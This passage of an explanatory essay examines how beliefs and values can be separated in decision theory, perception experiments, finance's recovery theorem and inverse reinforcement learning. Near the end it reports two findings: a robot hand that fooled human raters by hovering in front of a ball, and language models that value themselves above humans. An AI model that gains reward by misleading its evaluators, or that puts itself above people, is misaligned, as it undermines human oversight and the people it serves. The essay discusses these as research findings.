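Others reject the proof or narrow its scope. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that it depends on an assumption that is false by Lewis's own principles. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests that an anti-Humean could adopt a version of causal decision theory, or say that the proof applies only to extremely idealised agents.

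### Evidence about U

Even if the rewriting is consistent, the beliefs about U may not be beliefs in any useful sense. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the detective's record is wrong, he should correct the record. If the shopper's basket doesn't match his list, he should change what is in the basket. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) discuss this example as an illustration of a popular view, which they oppose, that beliefs are supposed to fit the world and desires are supposed to make the world fit them. Even if the view fails as a definition, it is a reason to ask what would lead an agent to correct her beliefs about U.

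Bordley and LiCalzi's proof places the target in a separate probability space from the states of the world, so nothing that happens in the world is evidence about the target. Castagnoli and Li Calzi likewise note that an agent learns nothing about her threshold from the lotteries she has faced or from their results. They offer three interpretations of the threshold, including the value of walking away from the decision and a standard of what it is fair to expect, but say they find none of them completely convincing.

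If the woman with the umbrella really were uncertain about a target, she would want to learn what it was before she left home. With a probability of 0.6, she would learn that carrying an umbrella was good enough, and would carry it and be sure of success. Otherwise she would leave it at home and have a 0.8 chance of success. Learning the target would raise her overall chance of meeting it from 0.8 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, so she should be willing to give up something for the information. If 0.6 is only her utility for carrying an umbrella, she has no target to learn about and no reason to give up anything.

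Some targets do have this kind of uncertainty. Bordley and LiCalzi describe a university department whose members all want it to rank among the top five in the country but disagree about how many publications that will take. They can settle the disagreement by studying the rankings. In another example, company executives propose minimum profit targets of 8–12, 9–11 and 10–14 per cent, then discuss their reasons. *Elicitation in Target-Oriented Utility* recommends choosing a benchmark that is easy to identify, such as the status quo, so that data and models can inform the agent's estimates.

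But such a factual target does not give everyone the same final goal. The department members' disagreement about publications is a difference in beliefs because they all want a high ranking. A colleague who cares only about his own reputation has a different target, and evidence about the rankings will not change that. Bordley and LiCalzi warn that the usual notation for utilities hides this difference. To give him the same goal as the others, a theorist would have to replace the ranking with something vaguer, such as "success", and say that he has different beliefs about what success is. It would then be unclear what evidence could show that he was wrong.

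If no evidence could change these beliefs, the theorist loses the ordinary connection between belief and error. The woman and her neighbour could share everything they know and still expect different amounts of U from the same umbrella, without either having made a mistake. The theorist would also need to distinguish these beliefs from her beliefs about rain, which change when she sees a forecast. The unchanging beliefs would contain the same numbers as her old utility function.

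## What further evidence could tell the pairs apart?

Watching an agent learn cannot tell two pairs apart if one is a reweighted version of the other. Ordinary beliefs, unlike the supposed beliefs about U, do change with the evidence, but both pairs predict the same choices after every observation. The cyclist who came off the bridge helped the observer only because the two accounts of the woman's walk were not equivalent pairs.

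### Learning with equivalent pairs

Write L(e|w) for the probability of observation e in world w. After seeing e, the original agent has the credences

P(w|e) = P(w)L(e|w) / N, where N = Σ P(w)L(e|w)

The reweighted agent starts from P′(w) = P(w)c(w)/Z. Suppose she agrees with the original agent about L, so that they differ only in their priors. Her credences become

P′(w|e) = P(w)c(w)L(e|w) / (Z × N′), where N′ = Σ P′(w)L(e|w)

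Her utilities are still U(o)/c(w), so c(w) cancels as it did before:

EU′(a|e) = Σ P′(w|e) × [U(o(a, w)) / c(w)]

= [1/(Z × N′)] × Σ P(w)L(e|w) × U(o(a, w))

= [N/(Z × N′)] × EU(a|e)

The number in front is positive and the same for every act, so the two agents still rank all acts alike.

In the umbrella example, suppose a forecaster predicts rain on 80 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of dry ones. Today she predicts rain:

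| | P(rain) before | P(rain) after | EU(carry) after | EU(leave) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Reweighted pair | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.84 | 3.2 |

In both rows, the agent now carries her umbrella, which is worth 1.2 times as much as leaving it. More forecasts would not help the observer tell the rows apart. Seeing whether she will pay for a forecast would not help either, because "buy the forecast and carry the umbrella if it predicts rain" is itself an act, and reweighting preserves the ranking of all acts.

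Nau reaches a similar conclusion about bets for money. An agent's betting rates follow Bayes' rule as she learns, so an observer can predict her choices without identifying her true prior. Nau assumes that, once the truth of the hypothesis is fixed, she neither influences the experiment nor cares about its result for its own sake.

The two agents could act differently if they disagreed about the forecaster. If the reweighted agent thought the forecasts were uninformative, her credence in rain would stay at 0.5 and she would leave the umbrella at home. The observer would then know that the two agents trust the forecaster to different degrees, but not how likely either had thought rain was before the forecast.

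### April and Autumn

Learning can tell apart pairs that match only on some options. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, an essay from the effective altruism community, describes two billionaires, April and Autumn, who want to save as many lives as possible. At first, both give to a malaria charity. They think research on AI alignment has a 0.001 per cent chance of success, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives, so they expect the research to save the equivalent of only 100,000 lives.

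Both later switch to funding the research. April now thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of success. Autumn still puts the chance at 0.001 per cent, but moral arguments about the distant future have convinced her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Each now expects the research to save 1 billion lives. The essay concludes that their behaviour alone cannot show which of them changed her beliefs and which changed her values.

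This is true of the decision to fund the research, but April and Autumn may make different decisions later. Suppose new evidence multiplies the odds of success by five. April's odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of about 0.357, so she expects 3.57 billion lives. Autumn's probability rises almost fivefold, to just under 0.005 per cent, so she expects about 5 billion. If they could now save 4 billion lives for certain another way, April would do that and Autumn would keep funding the research. April's estimate rises less because her probability was already substantial, and even certain success would be worth only 10 billion lives to her.

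The observer could also have told them apart before the new evidence arrived, by offering each a choice between saving 50 lives for certain and a bet that saves 1,000 lives if the research would succeed. The bet is worth 100 lives to April and a hundredth of a life to Autumn, so only April would choose it.

To be equivalent to April, Autumn would need stranger values. She would have to count every life, however she saved it, as worth 10,000 times as much in worlds where the research succeeds and 0.9 times as much in worlds where it fails. After the new evidence, she would value the sure 4 billion lives at about 5.6 billion and the research at 5 billion, so she would choose the sure lives, as April does.

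A commenter on the essay overlooks this kind of adjustment. The commenter imagines a founder whose company has a 10 per cent chance of making $9 billion, but who would be more comfortable believing it has a 90 per cent chance of making $1 billion. Evidence that doubles the odds of success raises the 10 per cent to about 18 per cent, and the expected profit from $0.9 billion to $1.64 billion. The same evidence raises the 90 per cent only to about 95 per cent. The commenter says the founder's new probability would have to be 164 per cent to match the higher expected profit.

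But the founder's comfortable belief requires an impossible probability only if a dollar has the same value whether the company succeeds or fails. If the founder reweights everything, a sure billion counts as one ninth of a billion when the company succeeds and 9 billion when it fails. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, that averages 1 billion. After the evidence, the sure billion is worth about 0.58 billion and the company about 0.95 billion, which is again 1.64 times as much.

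### Experiments with priors and costs

Psychologists face the same problem when they study perception and movement. Their Bayesian models combine a prior with noisy information from the senses, then choose the response with the highest expected utility. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar point out in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* (2014) that researchers trust such models to recover people's priors and utilities, although different combinations can produce indistinguishable data. For instance, someone who keeps throwing a beanbag short of its target may expect targets to be nearby, or may consider overshooting worse than undershooting.

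People may not have separate priors and costs. *A nonlinear updating algorithm captures suboptimal inference* notes that in most experiments, simpler procedures with no direct access to either could produce the best possible behaviour. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) devised a test of this in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*. In the study of colour, metamers are lights that look the same but have different physical compositions. Prior–cost metamers are different combinations of a prior and a cost that have the same best policy. The experimenters switched people from one combination to another and observed whether the switch affected their behaviour.

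A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the switch is informative. A participant hears two clicks and tries to reproduce the interval between them. The intervals average 800 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 100, and the random errors in her perception have the same standard deviation. Her penalty grows with the square of the difference between her response and the true interval. Her best response is halfway between the interval she perceives and 800, so if she perceives 900, she should respond with 850. Now the experimenter lowers the average to 700 and changes the scoring so that the best score goes to a response 50 milliseconds longer than the true interval. If she perceives 900, her best estimate of the true interval is now 800, but her best response is still 850. The two changes cancel for every interval she might perceive.

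Someone who had learned the best responses by trial and error would have no reason to change them, but someone with separate models of the intervals and the scoring would have to revise both models. If she noticed the shorter intervals first, her response would fall from 850 towards 800, then return to 850 as she learned the new scoring.

Sohn and Jazayeri used the method in two tasks that researchers had traditionally explained with Bayesian theory. In the interval-timing task, the results supported the Bayesian account, in which people have internal models of the prior and the cost. In the visuomotor task, participants had to compensate for a rotation between their hand movements and what they saw, and the results did not support the Bayesian account. A theorist could still fit a prior and a cost to their behaviour, but these might not correspond to anything the participants had learned.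 The method is better at showing whether people keep the prior and the cost separate than at measuring an unknown prior, because the experimenter chooses both the intervals and the scoring.

Several researchers recommend measuring an unknown prior by varying how noisy the evidence is. If the clicks in the timing example become clear enough to halve the participant's errors of perception, her best estimate gives four fifths of the weight to what she perceives and one fifth to the average. When she perceives 900, the best response is then 880 under the first combination of prior and cost and 910 under the second. Clearer clicks weaken the influence of the prior but leave the 50-millisecond bonus unchanged, so the two no longer cancel.

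In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in simulations. Their method trains a neural network to approximate the best response for many different priors and costs, then uses the network to find which priors and costs could explain a set of responses. With a cost function that penalised overshooting and undershooting differently, the method could not easily separate a low prior from a high cost of overshooting. When the researchers gave it the true value of one, its estimates of the other improved. In another simulation, where the cost included the effort of responding, 45 trials at each of two noise levels gave more precise estimates of the prior and the effort cost than 90 trials at either level alone.

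Wei and Hahn (2024), in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, also found, in theory and in simulations, that an unknown cost function can be confounded with the prior, but that responses at several noise levels let researchers distinguish the two. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* argues that earlier research was too pessimistic about recovering the parts of a Bayesian model, and it too stresses the need for several noise levels.

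These results cannot hold for every possible cost function, so they do not contradict the derivation above, in which noisier or clearer clicks change only L. The original participant's prior averages 800 milliseconds, and reweighting can lower that average to 700. The new cost function must then make an error of a given size about 2.7 times as bad for each extra 100 milliseconds in the true interval. With that change, the two descriptions predict the same response at every level of noise. Straub and colleagues choose costs from a small set of formulas. Most of these describe the penalty for an error or the effort of a response, and none assigns an arbitrary weight to each possible stimulus. It is reasonable to think that a 50-millisecond error matters about equally to a participant whatever the interval, but the researchers are assuming this about her values, not inferring it from the data.

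The choice of cost function matters in practice. Straub and colleagues fitted seven cost functions to data from people who threw beanbags, slid a virtual puck towards a target or pushed with a specified force. For one participant in the force task, different cost functions gave very different estimates of her prior. For one participant in the puck task, the data could not show which cost function was best. Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026), in *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, note that modellers very often assume quadratic costs, although several earlier studies suggested other forms.

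### Risk-neutral probabilities

Market prices also mix beliefs with values. Suppose an investor can pay 18 cents today for a contract that pays $1 only if there is a slump, and 81 cents for one that pays $1 only if there is a boom. Economists call these amounts state prices. The slump price may be high because investors think a slump is likely, or because they expect to need money badly if one occurs.

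*The Recovery Theorem* (Ross 2015) writes a state price as the state's probability multiplied by a factor called the pricing kernel. In simple models, the kernel measures how much an extra dollar in that state is worth to investors compared with a dollar now. Dividing each state price by the sum of all the state prices gives the risk-neutral probabilities. Here the sum is 99 cents, so the risk-neutral probability of a slump is 0.18/0.99, or about 18 per cent. Traders use risk-neutral probabilities because they simplify calculations. They are the credences that fit the prices if a dollar is worth the same in both states, and Karni and Schmeidler proposed credences of this kind for Arrow's investor.

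Ross found that option prices implied a higher risk-neutral probability of a 25 per cent fall in share prices within a month than past returns suggested. Investors might have thought a crash more likely than history justified, or they might have been willing to pay a great deal to insure against one. Independent measurements of their risk aversion do not settle the question, because estimates of the usual coefficient range from two or three to 500.

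### Ross's recovery theorem

Ross claimed that state prices alone can separate the two factors if the economist knows them for every possible current state. An invented example shows how. Suppose the economy is always in a boom or a slump, with these prices for a dollar next year:

| Current state | Price of $1 in a boom | Price of $1 in a slump |
|---|---|---|
| Boom | $0.81 | $0.18 |
| Slump | $0.09 | $0.72 |

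Let m be the value of a dollar in a slump relative to a dollar in a boom, and let δ be the discount for waiting a year. The price of a slump dollar during a boom is then its probability times δm, and the price of a boom dollar during a slump is its probability times δ/m. If the economy stays in the same state, the price is the probability times δ. The probabilities of next year's states must add up to 1 from either starting point:

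0.81/δ + 0.18/(δm) = 1

0.09m/δ + 0.72/δ = 1

The only solution with m positive is m = 2 and δ = 0.9. A slump therefore follows a boom with probability 0.18/(0.9 × 2), or 10 per cent, rather than the risk-neutral 18 per cent. Once in a slump, the economy has an 80 per cent chance of staying there.

In the general case, the economist writes the prices as a matrix P and solves Pz = δz, where z lists the reciprocals of a dollar's value in each state. The Perron–Frobenius theorem from linear algebra guarantees exactly one positive solution, apart from its scale, if the prices leave no opportunity for riskless profit and the economy can get from any state to any other, possibly through other states. Ross also assumes that these prices do not depend on the calendar date.

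Ross separates beliefs from values with an assumption he calls transition independence, which limits the factors that reweighting may use. The kernel must be a constant discount multiplied by the ratio of a dollar's values in the two states, as in the example, where a single number m appears in both equations. If the value of money could change by unrelated factors on entering and leaving a slump, there would be too many unknowns, and Ross concedes that one could not then use the prices to separate probability from the kernel.

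### Objections to recovery

The theorem needs the prices in both rows of the table, but during a boom investors can observe only the first. Jensen, Lando and Pedersen (2019) describe the missing row as prices in "parallel universes" where today's state is different. Jackwerth and Menner (2017), in *Does the Ross Recovery Theorem work Empirically?*, explain that no market exists for the products that would reveal these prices, so economists estimate them by comparing options that expire at different times. The comparison is valid only if the prices for moving between states stay the same from month to month.

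The missing prices can change the answer a good deal. If a boom dollar cost $0.27 instead of $0.09 during a slump, and the prices investors see during a boom stayed the same, the same equations would give m = 1 and an 18 per cent chance of a slump after a boom. A sure dollar would then cost 99 cents in both states, so the riskless interest rate would be the same in both. Ross proved that whenever the rate is the same in every state, his method yields the risk-neutral probabilities, as if investors had no aversion to risk. He acknowledges that this result may seem strange, and attributes it to his assumption that the economy moves among a finite number of states.

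Jackwerth and Menner also report a theoretical objection by Borovička and colleagues, who showed in 2016 that Ross's method leaves out part of the kernel. Economists call this part the permanent component because it reflects shocks whose effects on the value of money do not fade. Ross's method in effect sets it to one. If it varies, each probability the method yields is the true probability multiplied by the permanent component, which is another case of reweighting. Bakshi and colleagues estimated this component from options on Treasury bond futures and found that it varied considerably.

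*Ross Recovery with Recurrent and Transient Processes* (2014) explains that recovery fails in general when the theorem is extended to continuous processes. It works if the process is recurrent, meaning that it keeps returning to conditions it has left, and the kernel has a suitable form. A transient process may drift away for good. For such processes, *The Martin Integral Representation of Markovian Pricing Kernels* (2015) shows that the economist must supply a growth or discount rate and information about where the process tends in the long run, because prices determine neither.

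Jackwerth and Menner tested the theorem on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. For each month, they recovered a probability distribution from option prices and recorded where in that distribution the next month's return fell. If the distributions were accurate, each return would be equally likely to fall in any tenth of its distribution. Three statistical tests rejected this. The same tests did not reject a forecast based only on the previous five years of returns.

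They found that the calculation was unstable. Without further constraints, it implied extremely high or low interest rates in some states. Reasonable constraints removed these extremes but made the kernel almost flat, so the recovered probabilities were close to the risk-neutral ones. Using a more general version of the theorem, Jensen and colleagues found that the average recovered return had some power to predict actual returns, but they too rejected the recovered distributions.

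These tests compare the recovered probabilities with what happened, but investors' beliefs can be wrong. If investors had expected crashes that never came, a method that recovered their beliefs perfectly would fail the tests. The results are therefore strong evidence against using the theorem to forecast returns, but less direct evidence against using it to find out what investors believe. The calculation's instability is a problem for both uses.

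### Reports and measurements of internal states

An observer could also ask April and Autumn how likely they think the research is to succeed, as DeGroot's approach requires. Economists already poll investors about the returns they expect. Such answers concern the world as the speaker thinks it is, unlike answers about hypothetical acts. But the observer has to assume that the speaker is sincere, that she means the same thing by "10 per cent" as he does, and that the credence she reports is the one that guides her choices.

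Paying people for accuracy is a common way to encourage sincerity, but it brings back the problem of state-dependent utility. Suppose an experimenter asks Mr Smith for the probability q that his wife will live, and fines him £100 × (1 − q)² if she lives and £100 × q² if she dies. If a pound is worth the same to him either way, he does best by reporting his true credence. But if his credence is 1/2 and a pound is worth twice as much to him if she lives, he does best by reporting 2/3. That report costs him about £11 if she lives and about £44 if she dies, when he will care less about money, whereas reporting 1/2 would cost him £25 either way. The fines make his report a bet, so he reports the same 2/3 that his other bets implied.

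Neuroscientists can look for beliefs in the brain instead, but Haefner (2025) explains in *Metamers and Mixtures* that they need two hypotheses to connect a Bayesian model with neural activity, one about which unknown feature of the world a group of neurons represents and one about how the neurons' activity encodes beliefs about it. Suppose some neurons in the woman with the umbrella become more active as rain becomes more likely. Their activity this morning could stand for a credence of 0.2 under one code and 0.5 under another. They might also track how much she has to lose from rain rather than how likely she thinks it is. An experimenter could check this by raising the stakes without giving her new evidence about the weather. If the neurons became more active, he would have reason to doubt that they represented her credence alone. If they did not, he would still need the code to know whether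 her credence was 0.2 or 0.5.

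## How do methods that infer goals from behaviour deal with unknown beliefs?

Engineers who want a machine to help someone often cannot specify her goals in advance, so they have the machine infer them from what she does. The main method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the machine looks for the behaviour that produces the most reward over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it sensible. The reward function serves as the person's utility function. Her beliefs are represented by transition probabilities, the chances she gives to each possible result of an action.

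A machine could copy an agent's behaviour without knowing her rewards. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that to predict what she will do in a changed environment, an observer needs to know her actual rewards.

### Rewards that fit known beliefs

Suppose a woman steers a robot along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. She has a left button and a right button, and the game ends when the robot reaches a treasure in cell 5. An observer knows that she understands the corridor perfectly, and he sees her press the right button every time. She may want the treasure, or she may enjoy pressing that button. She may even be indifferent to everything, which would make any behaviour as good as any other.

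Cao and colleagues work out how large this ambiguity is for an agent who does not always choose the best action but chooses better actions more often. Write π(a|s) for how often she chooses action a in situation s, and T(s′|s, a) for the probability that this action leads to situation s′. Let γ be the rate at which she discounts the future, and λ a number that is larger the more randomly she chooses. Then this reward function fits her behaviour:

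f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) × v(s′)

Here v(s) is the total value she expects from situation s onwards, and the formula works for any values of v. In the corridor she can act from four cells and has two buttons in each, so the observer has eight rewards to infer. He gets only four independent numbers from her behaviour, because the frequency of left presses in a cell fixes the frequency of right presses. The four missing numbers are the values of being in each cell. An action can attract her because of its immediate reward or because of where it leads, and the observer sees only the combined effect.

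The observer can separate them by watching her in a second environment. Suppose he swaps what the two buttons do. She will switch to the left button if she wants the robot to go right, but keep pressing the right one if she enjoys pressing it. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine her rewards, apart from an added constant, if the rewards are the same in both and her actions have sufficiently different effects in each. Observing her under two different discount rates can also work. If the environments are nearly alike, though, small errors in measuring how often she takes each action can produce large errors in the inferred rewards.

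The proof assumes that she acts on the true transition probabilities. If nobody told her about the rewiring, she might keep pressing the right button even though she cares only about the treasure. The observer would then conclude that she valued pressing the button.

### A false belief or an unusual goal

Now suppose the corridor ends in a wall on the left, but the woman believes a passage runs from cell 1 to cell 5, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. The treasure is worth 10 to her and each press costs 1. From cell 2, she thinks the treasure is two presses away to the left and three to the right, so she presses left. (This example adapts one from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024).)

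The second and third columns below show what each button is worth to her, which is 10 minus the number of presses she expects to need if she starts with that button. The last two columns give the rewards of a different woman, who knows about the wall and has no interest in the treasure.

| Robot's cell | Value of left, if she believes in the passage | Value of right, if she believes in the passage | Reward for left, if she knows about the wall | Reward for right, if she knows about the wall |
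|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | −2 | 0 |

Both women press left in cells 1 and 2 and right in cells 3 and 4. The second woman loses nothing by doing so and would lose something by pressing the other button. We find her rewards by subtracting the higher value in each row from both values in that row. The same subtraction works for any other belief about the corridor, so an observer cannot rule out any belief from the button presses alone. Similarly, an observer can replace T in the formula of Cao and colleagues with any transition probabilities, true or false, and still get a reward function that fits.

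These two descriptions are not equivalent pairs, because only the first woman would pay somebody to hand her the treasure. But an observer who sees only the presses has no evidence about who would pay. If he assumes that the first woman's beliefs are true, as most methods of inverse reinforcement learning do, he will attribute the second woman's rewards to her. A helper robot with a correct map that tried to earn those rewards would go from cell 2 to the left-hand wall and push against it indefinitely. Given her real goal, it would go right and reach the treasure in three moves.

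A real person would probably notice after a few bumps that there was no passage, and an observer who saw her turn round would have good evidence that she had been mistaken. Most of the methods below treat her beliefs as fixed. That assumption suits someone who still misunderstands a machine after practising with it.

### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

One approach is to estimate the agent's beliefs along with its goals. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) use recordings of an agent's behaviour to estimate its rewards, the transition probabilities it believes in and the real transition probabilities. Their program calculates how probable the recorded actions and results would be under a given combination of the three, then repeatedly adjusts the combination to raise that probability.

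Herman and colleagues wanted to use recordings more efficiently. An expert driver's recordings contain little data on bad routes because the expert avoids them, but that avoidance is evidence about those routes. They tested the method on simulated navigation over satellite images, where a move succeeded 80 per cent of the time on open ground and 30 per cent in forest. The method needed far fewer recordings than two earlier methods to produce good estimates.

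In this test, however, they assumed that the expert knew the true probabilities, so every recorded result was evidence about both the expert's beliefs and the terrain. Without that assumption, the results show only how the world works, and only the expert's actions are evidence about the expert's beliefs and rewards. The two women in the corridor press the same buttons, so the program would have no basis for choosing between the two descriptions.

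Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, avoid this by estimating beliefs first. They observe someone performing tasks whose rewards they know, find the beliefs that best explain her actions, and use those beliefs to infer her rewards in new tasks. For example, an observer could pay the woman to bring the robot to cell 5. If she presses left in cell 2, he can infer that she believes the passage exists, provided she wants the payment.

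A single task is not enough, because a belief that every button leads straight to the goal would explain anything she did. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks. They also try restricting the possible beliefs to those in which each action has a result that some action could really have. This makes the estimates more accurate when her beliefs are close to the truth. In the corridor, the restriction would rule out what she actually believes, since no button takes the robot from cell 1 to cell 5.

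In a simulated grid, the two-stage method recovered accurate rewards from a user with false beliefs. A version of Herman and colleagues' approach, which estimated rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm can in principle work with unknown rewards, but that this usually makes the beliefs too hard to learn.

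They also asked 12 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. There were nine possible landing sites, which gave nine tasks with known goals. The players' actions suited a slower game better than the real one. A program then used the estimated beliefs to work out where each player expected the craft to go, and fired the thrusters that would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

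The improvement is evidence that the estimated beliefs were useful, but nobody knows what the players believed. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which would help someone who understood the game but reacted too slowly. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may know how a system works but lack the computing resources to plan with that knowledge.

Later work has kept some restriction of this kind. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) returns to estimating rewards and beliefs jointly. It explains that an algorithm can attribute the same action to a high reward or to the agent's false optimism about the results, and so recommends constraining both. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) sets up joint inference of an agent's goal and beliefs, but then assumes that the agent knows its environment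 perfectly, which leaves only the goal and the actual state of the environment to infer.

### Choices between clips

People can also communicate their goals by choosing between clips of a machine's behaviour. Suppose the woman sees two clips of the robot, both starting in cell 2. In clip A it moves one cell left, to cell 1, and in clip B it moves two cells right, to cell 4. Many methods assume that she compares the total reward within each clip. If each move has a reward of −1, A scores −1 and B scores −2, so these methods predict that she will prefer A whatever she believes about the corridor.

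Marklund and Van Roy think people also consider what will happen next. In their model, she scores a clip by adding the reward within it to the value she expects from its final position. If she believes the passage exists, cells 1 and 4 are both one move from the treasure and worth 9, so A scores 8 and B scores 7. If she knows about the wall, cell 1 is four moves away and worth 6, so A scores 5. B still scores 7, so she prefers B.

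An observer can separate the woman's rewards from her expectations by having her compare two clips that end in the same place. In the first, the robot pushes against the left-hand wall, stays in cell 1 and then moves to cell 2. In the second, it moves directly from cell 1 to cell 2. Her expectations about cell 2 affect both clips' scores equally, so they cancel. If she wants the treasure, she prefers the second clip because it wastes no move, whereas the woman with the unusual rewards is indifferent because pushing against the wall carries no penalty for her.

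Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general if some reward function represents her preferences about the long-run future, and if she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. Under these assumptions, any combination of rewards and expected values that reproduces her choices includes a reward function that represents her real preferences, even if the futures she imagines are wrong. They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them thought the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. With about 15,000 comparisons of short clips, the method recovered nearly the same rewards from both people's choices. Learning was faster when the clips in each pair ended in the same cell.

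The method depends on her judging what the clips actually show, not whether each press was a good decision. If she judged the decisions, pushing left in cell 1 would seem right to her, because she thinks it should have taken the robot to the treasure. The observer would then recover the unusual rewards in the last two columns of the table, and Marklund and Van Roy show that none of the scoring rules they consider prevents this. A clip of the robot hitting the wall might also convince her that there is no passage, and her expectations would then change during the experiment. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling such changes in future work.

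They also assume that her rewards depend only on what the observer can see, which they describe as a strong assumption. Suppose the clips do not show whether the treasure is genuine. She may be sure it is and value it at 10, or she may think there is an even chance it is a worthless fake and value a genuine one at 20. Her expected reward is 10 either way, so reweighting remains possible for facts the clips leave out.

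### What a human evaluator believes

Developers train language models partly on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, but an evaluator may misunderstand what she is rating. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback. Lang and Forré propose treating the feedback as a rating of the behaviour the evaluator believed she saw.

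They describe behaviour by a list of features, and assume that an evaluator's rating adds up the features she believes are present, each multiplied by how much she likes it. Suppose the features are grasping the ball and hovering in front of it, and she gives these ratings:

| What the hand did | What she believes it did | Her rating |
|---|---|---|
| hovered | grasped | 10 |
| hovered, then grasped | hovered, then grasped | 10 |

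An observer who saw only the first row and ignored her beliefs would conclude that hovering was worth 10. An observer who knew her beliefs would conclude from that row that grasping was worth 10, but would learn nothing about the value of hovering. The second row shows that hovering is worth 0, because both features together are worth 10 and grasping alone is worth 10.

Lang and Forré use linear algebra to derive the general rule. The remaining ambiguity is the set of all changes to her values that would alter the worth of some possible behaviour but none of her ratings. It disappears if the observer can obtain the features of every possible behaviour by adding, subtracting and scaling the combinations of features she believed she saw. In the example, subtracting the first row's beliefs from the second row's leaves only the hovering feature.

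To do this, the observer must know what she believed. A rating of 10 for the first video could come from an evaluator who wanted grasping and was fooled, or from one who wanted hovering and saw it correctly. Lang and Forré point out that a model with only one feature, "goodness", can represent any evaluator by treating her ratings as measures of how much goodness she believes is present. This closely resembles Taylor's U. They consider such a model useless for inference, because an observer would already have to know her values to specify how much goodness each behaviour contains.

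Nobody can list an evaluator's features exactly, but Lang and Forré show that a broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models. Their results are theoretical, so it is an open empirical question whether such a model would match the beliefs of actual evaluators.

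### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers have also inferred the values of AI systems from their choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models (18 open-source and five proprietary) pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each prompt described the two options as observations about the world and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. The model had to answer A or B. The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders, because order can affect the answer, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

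They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is its variance and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If x's average is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. These distances between utilities come from how consistently the model chooses, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained theirs from lotteries.

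Larger models gave more consistent answers, and a single set of utilities fitted those answers better. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, which violate transitivity, and found that in the largest models the probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes was below 1 per cent. They conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and report that some models value themselves above humans.

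The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the models rank the outcomes consistently. But the fitted utilities could easily reflect beliefs as well as values, as Jeffrey's desirabilities do, because the prompt covers everything an observation implies. Suppose one language model expects property rights for AIs to be harmless but gives them a value of −4 in themselves. Another gives the rights themselves a value of 0 but thinks there is a 50% chance that they would lead to a financial crisis, which it values at −8. The expected value is −4 for both, so the two models could give the same answers about this outcome. Similarly, a model might rank its own survival highly because it expected to save many lives.

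Mazeika and colleagues also examine whether a model values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. If the model accepts the stated chances, this is a useful test of whether the distances between its fitted utilities mean what they do in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. But the utilities of a model that passed would still depend on its beliefs. Both of the imagined models, for example, would assign −2 to a lottery with equal chances of the property rights and an outcome worth 0.

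The difference between a model's values and its predictions would matter to anyone trying to change its values. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to adopt the preferences of a citizen assembly. If a model opposes property rights for AIs only because it expects a crisis, training it to support those rights might change its values or its prediction, and we could not tell which from its new answer to the same question.

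An experimenter could ask the models how likely a crisis would be, although their reports might not match the probabilities behind their choices. He could also specify in the outcome that AIs gain property rights and no crisis follows. The first model would still value this at −4, and the second would value it at 0. But he would have to think of the crisis first, and a model might have many other expectations about the law. Savage's theorist had the same difficulty deciding when he had described a prize in enough detail.

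## Does the result hold for agents that cannot reason perfectly?

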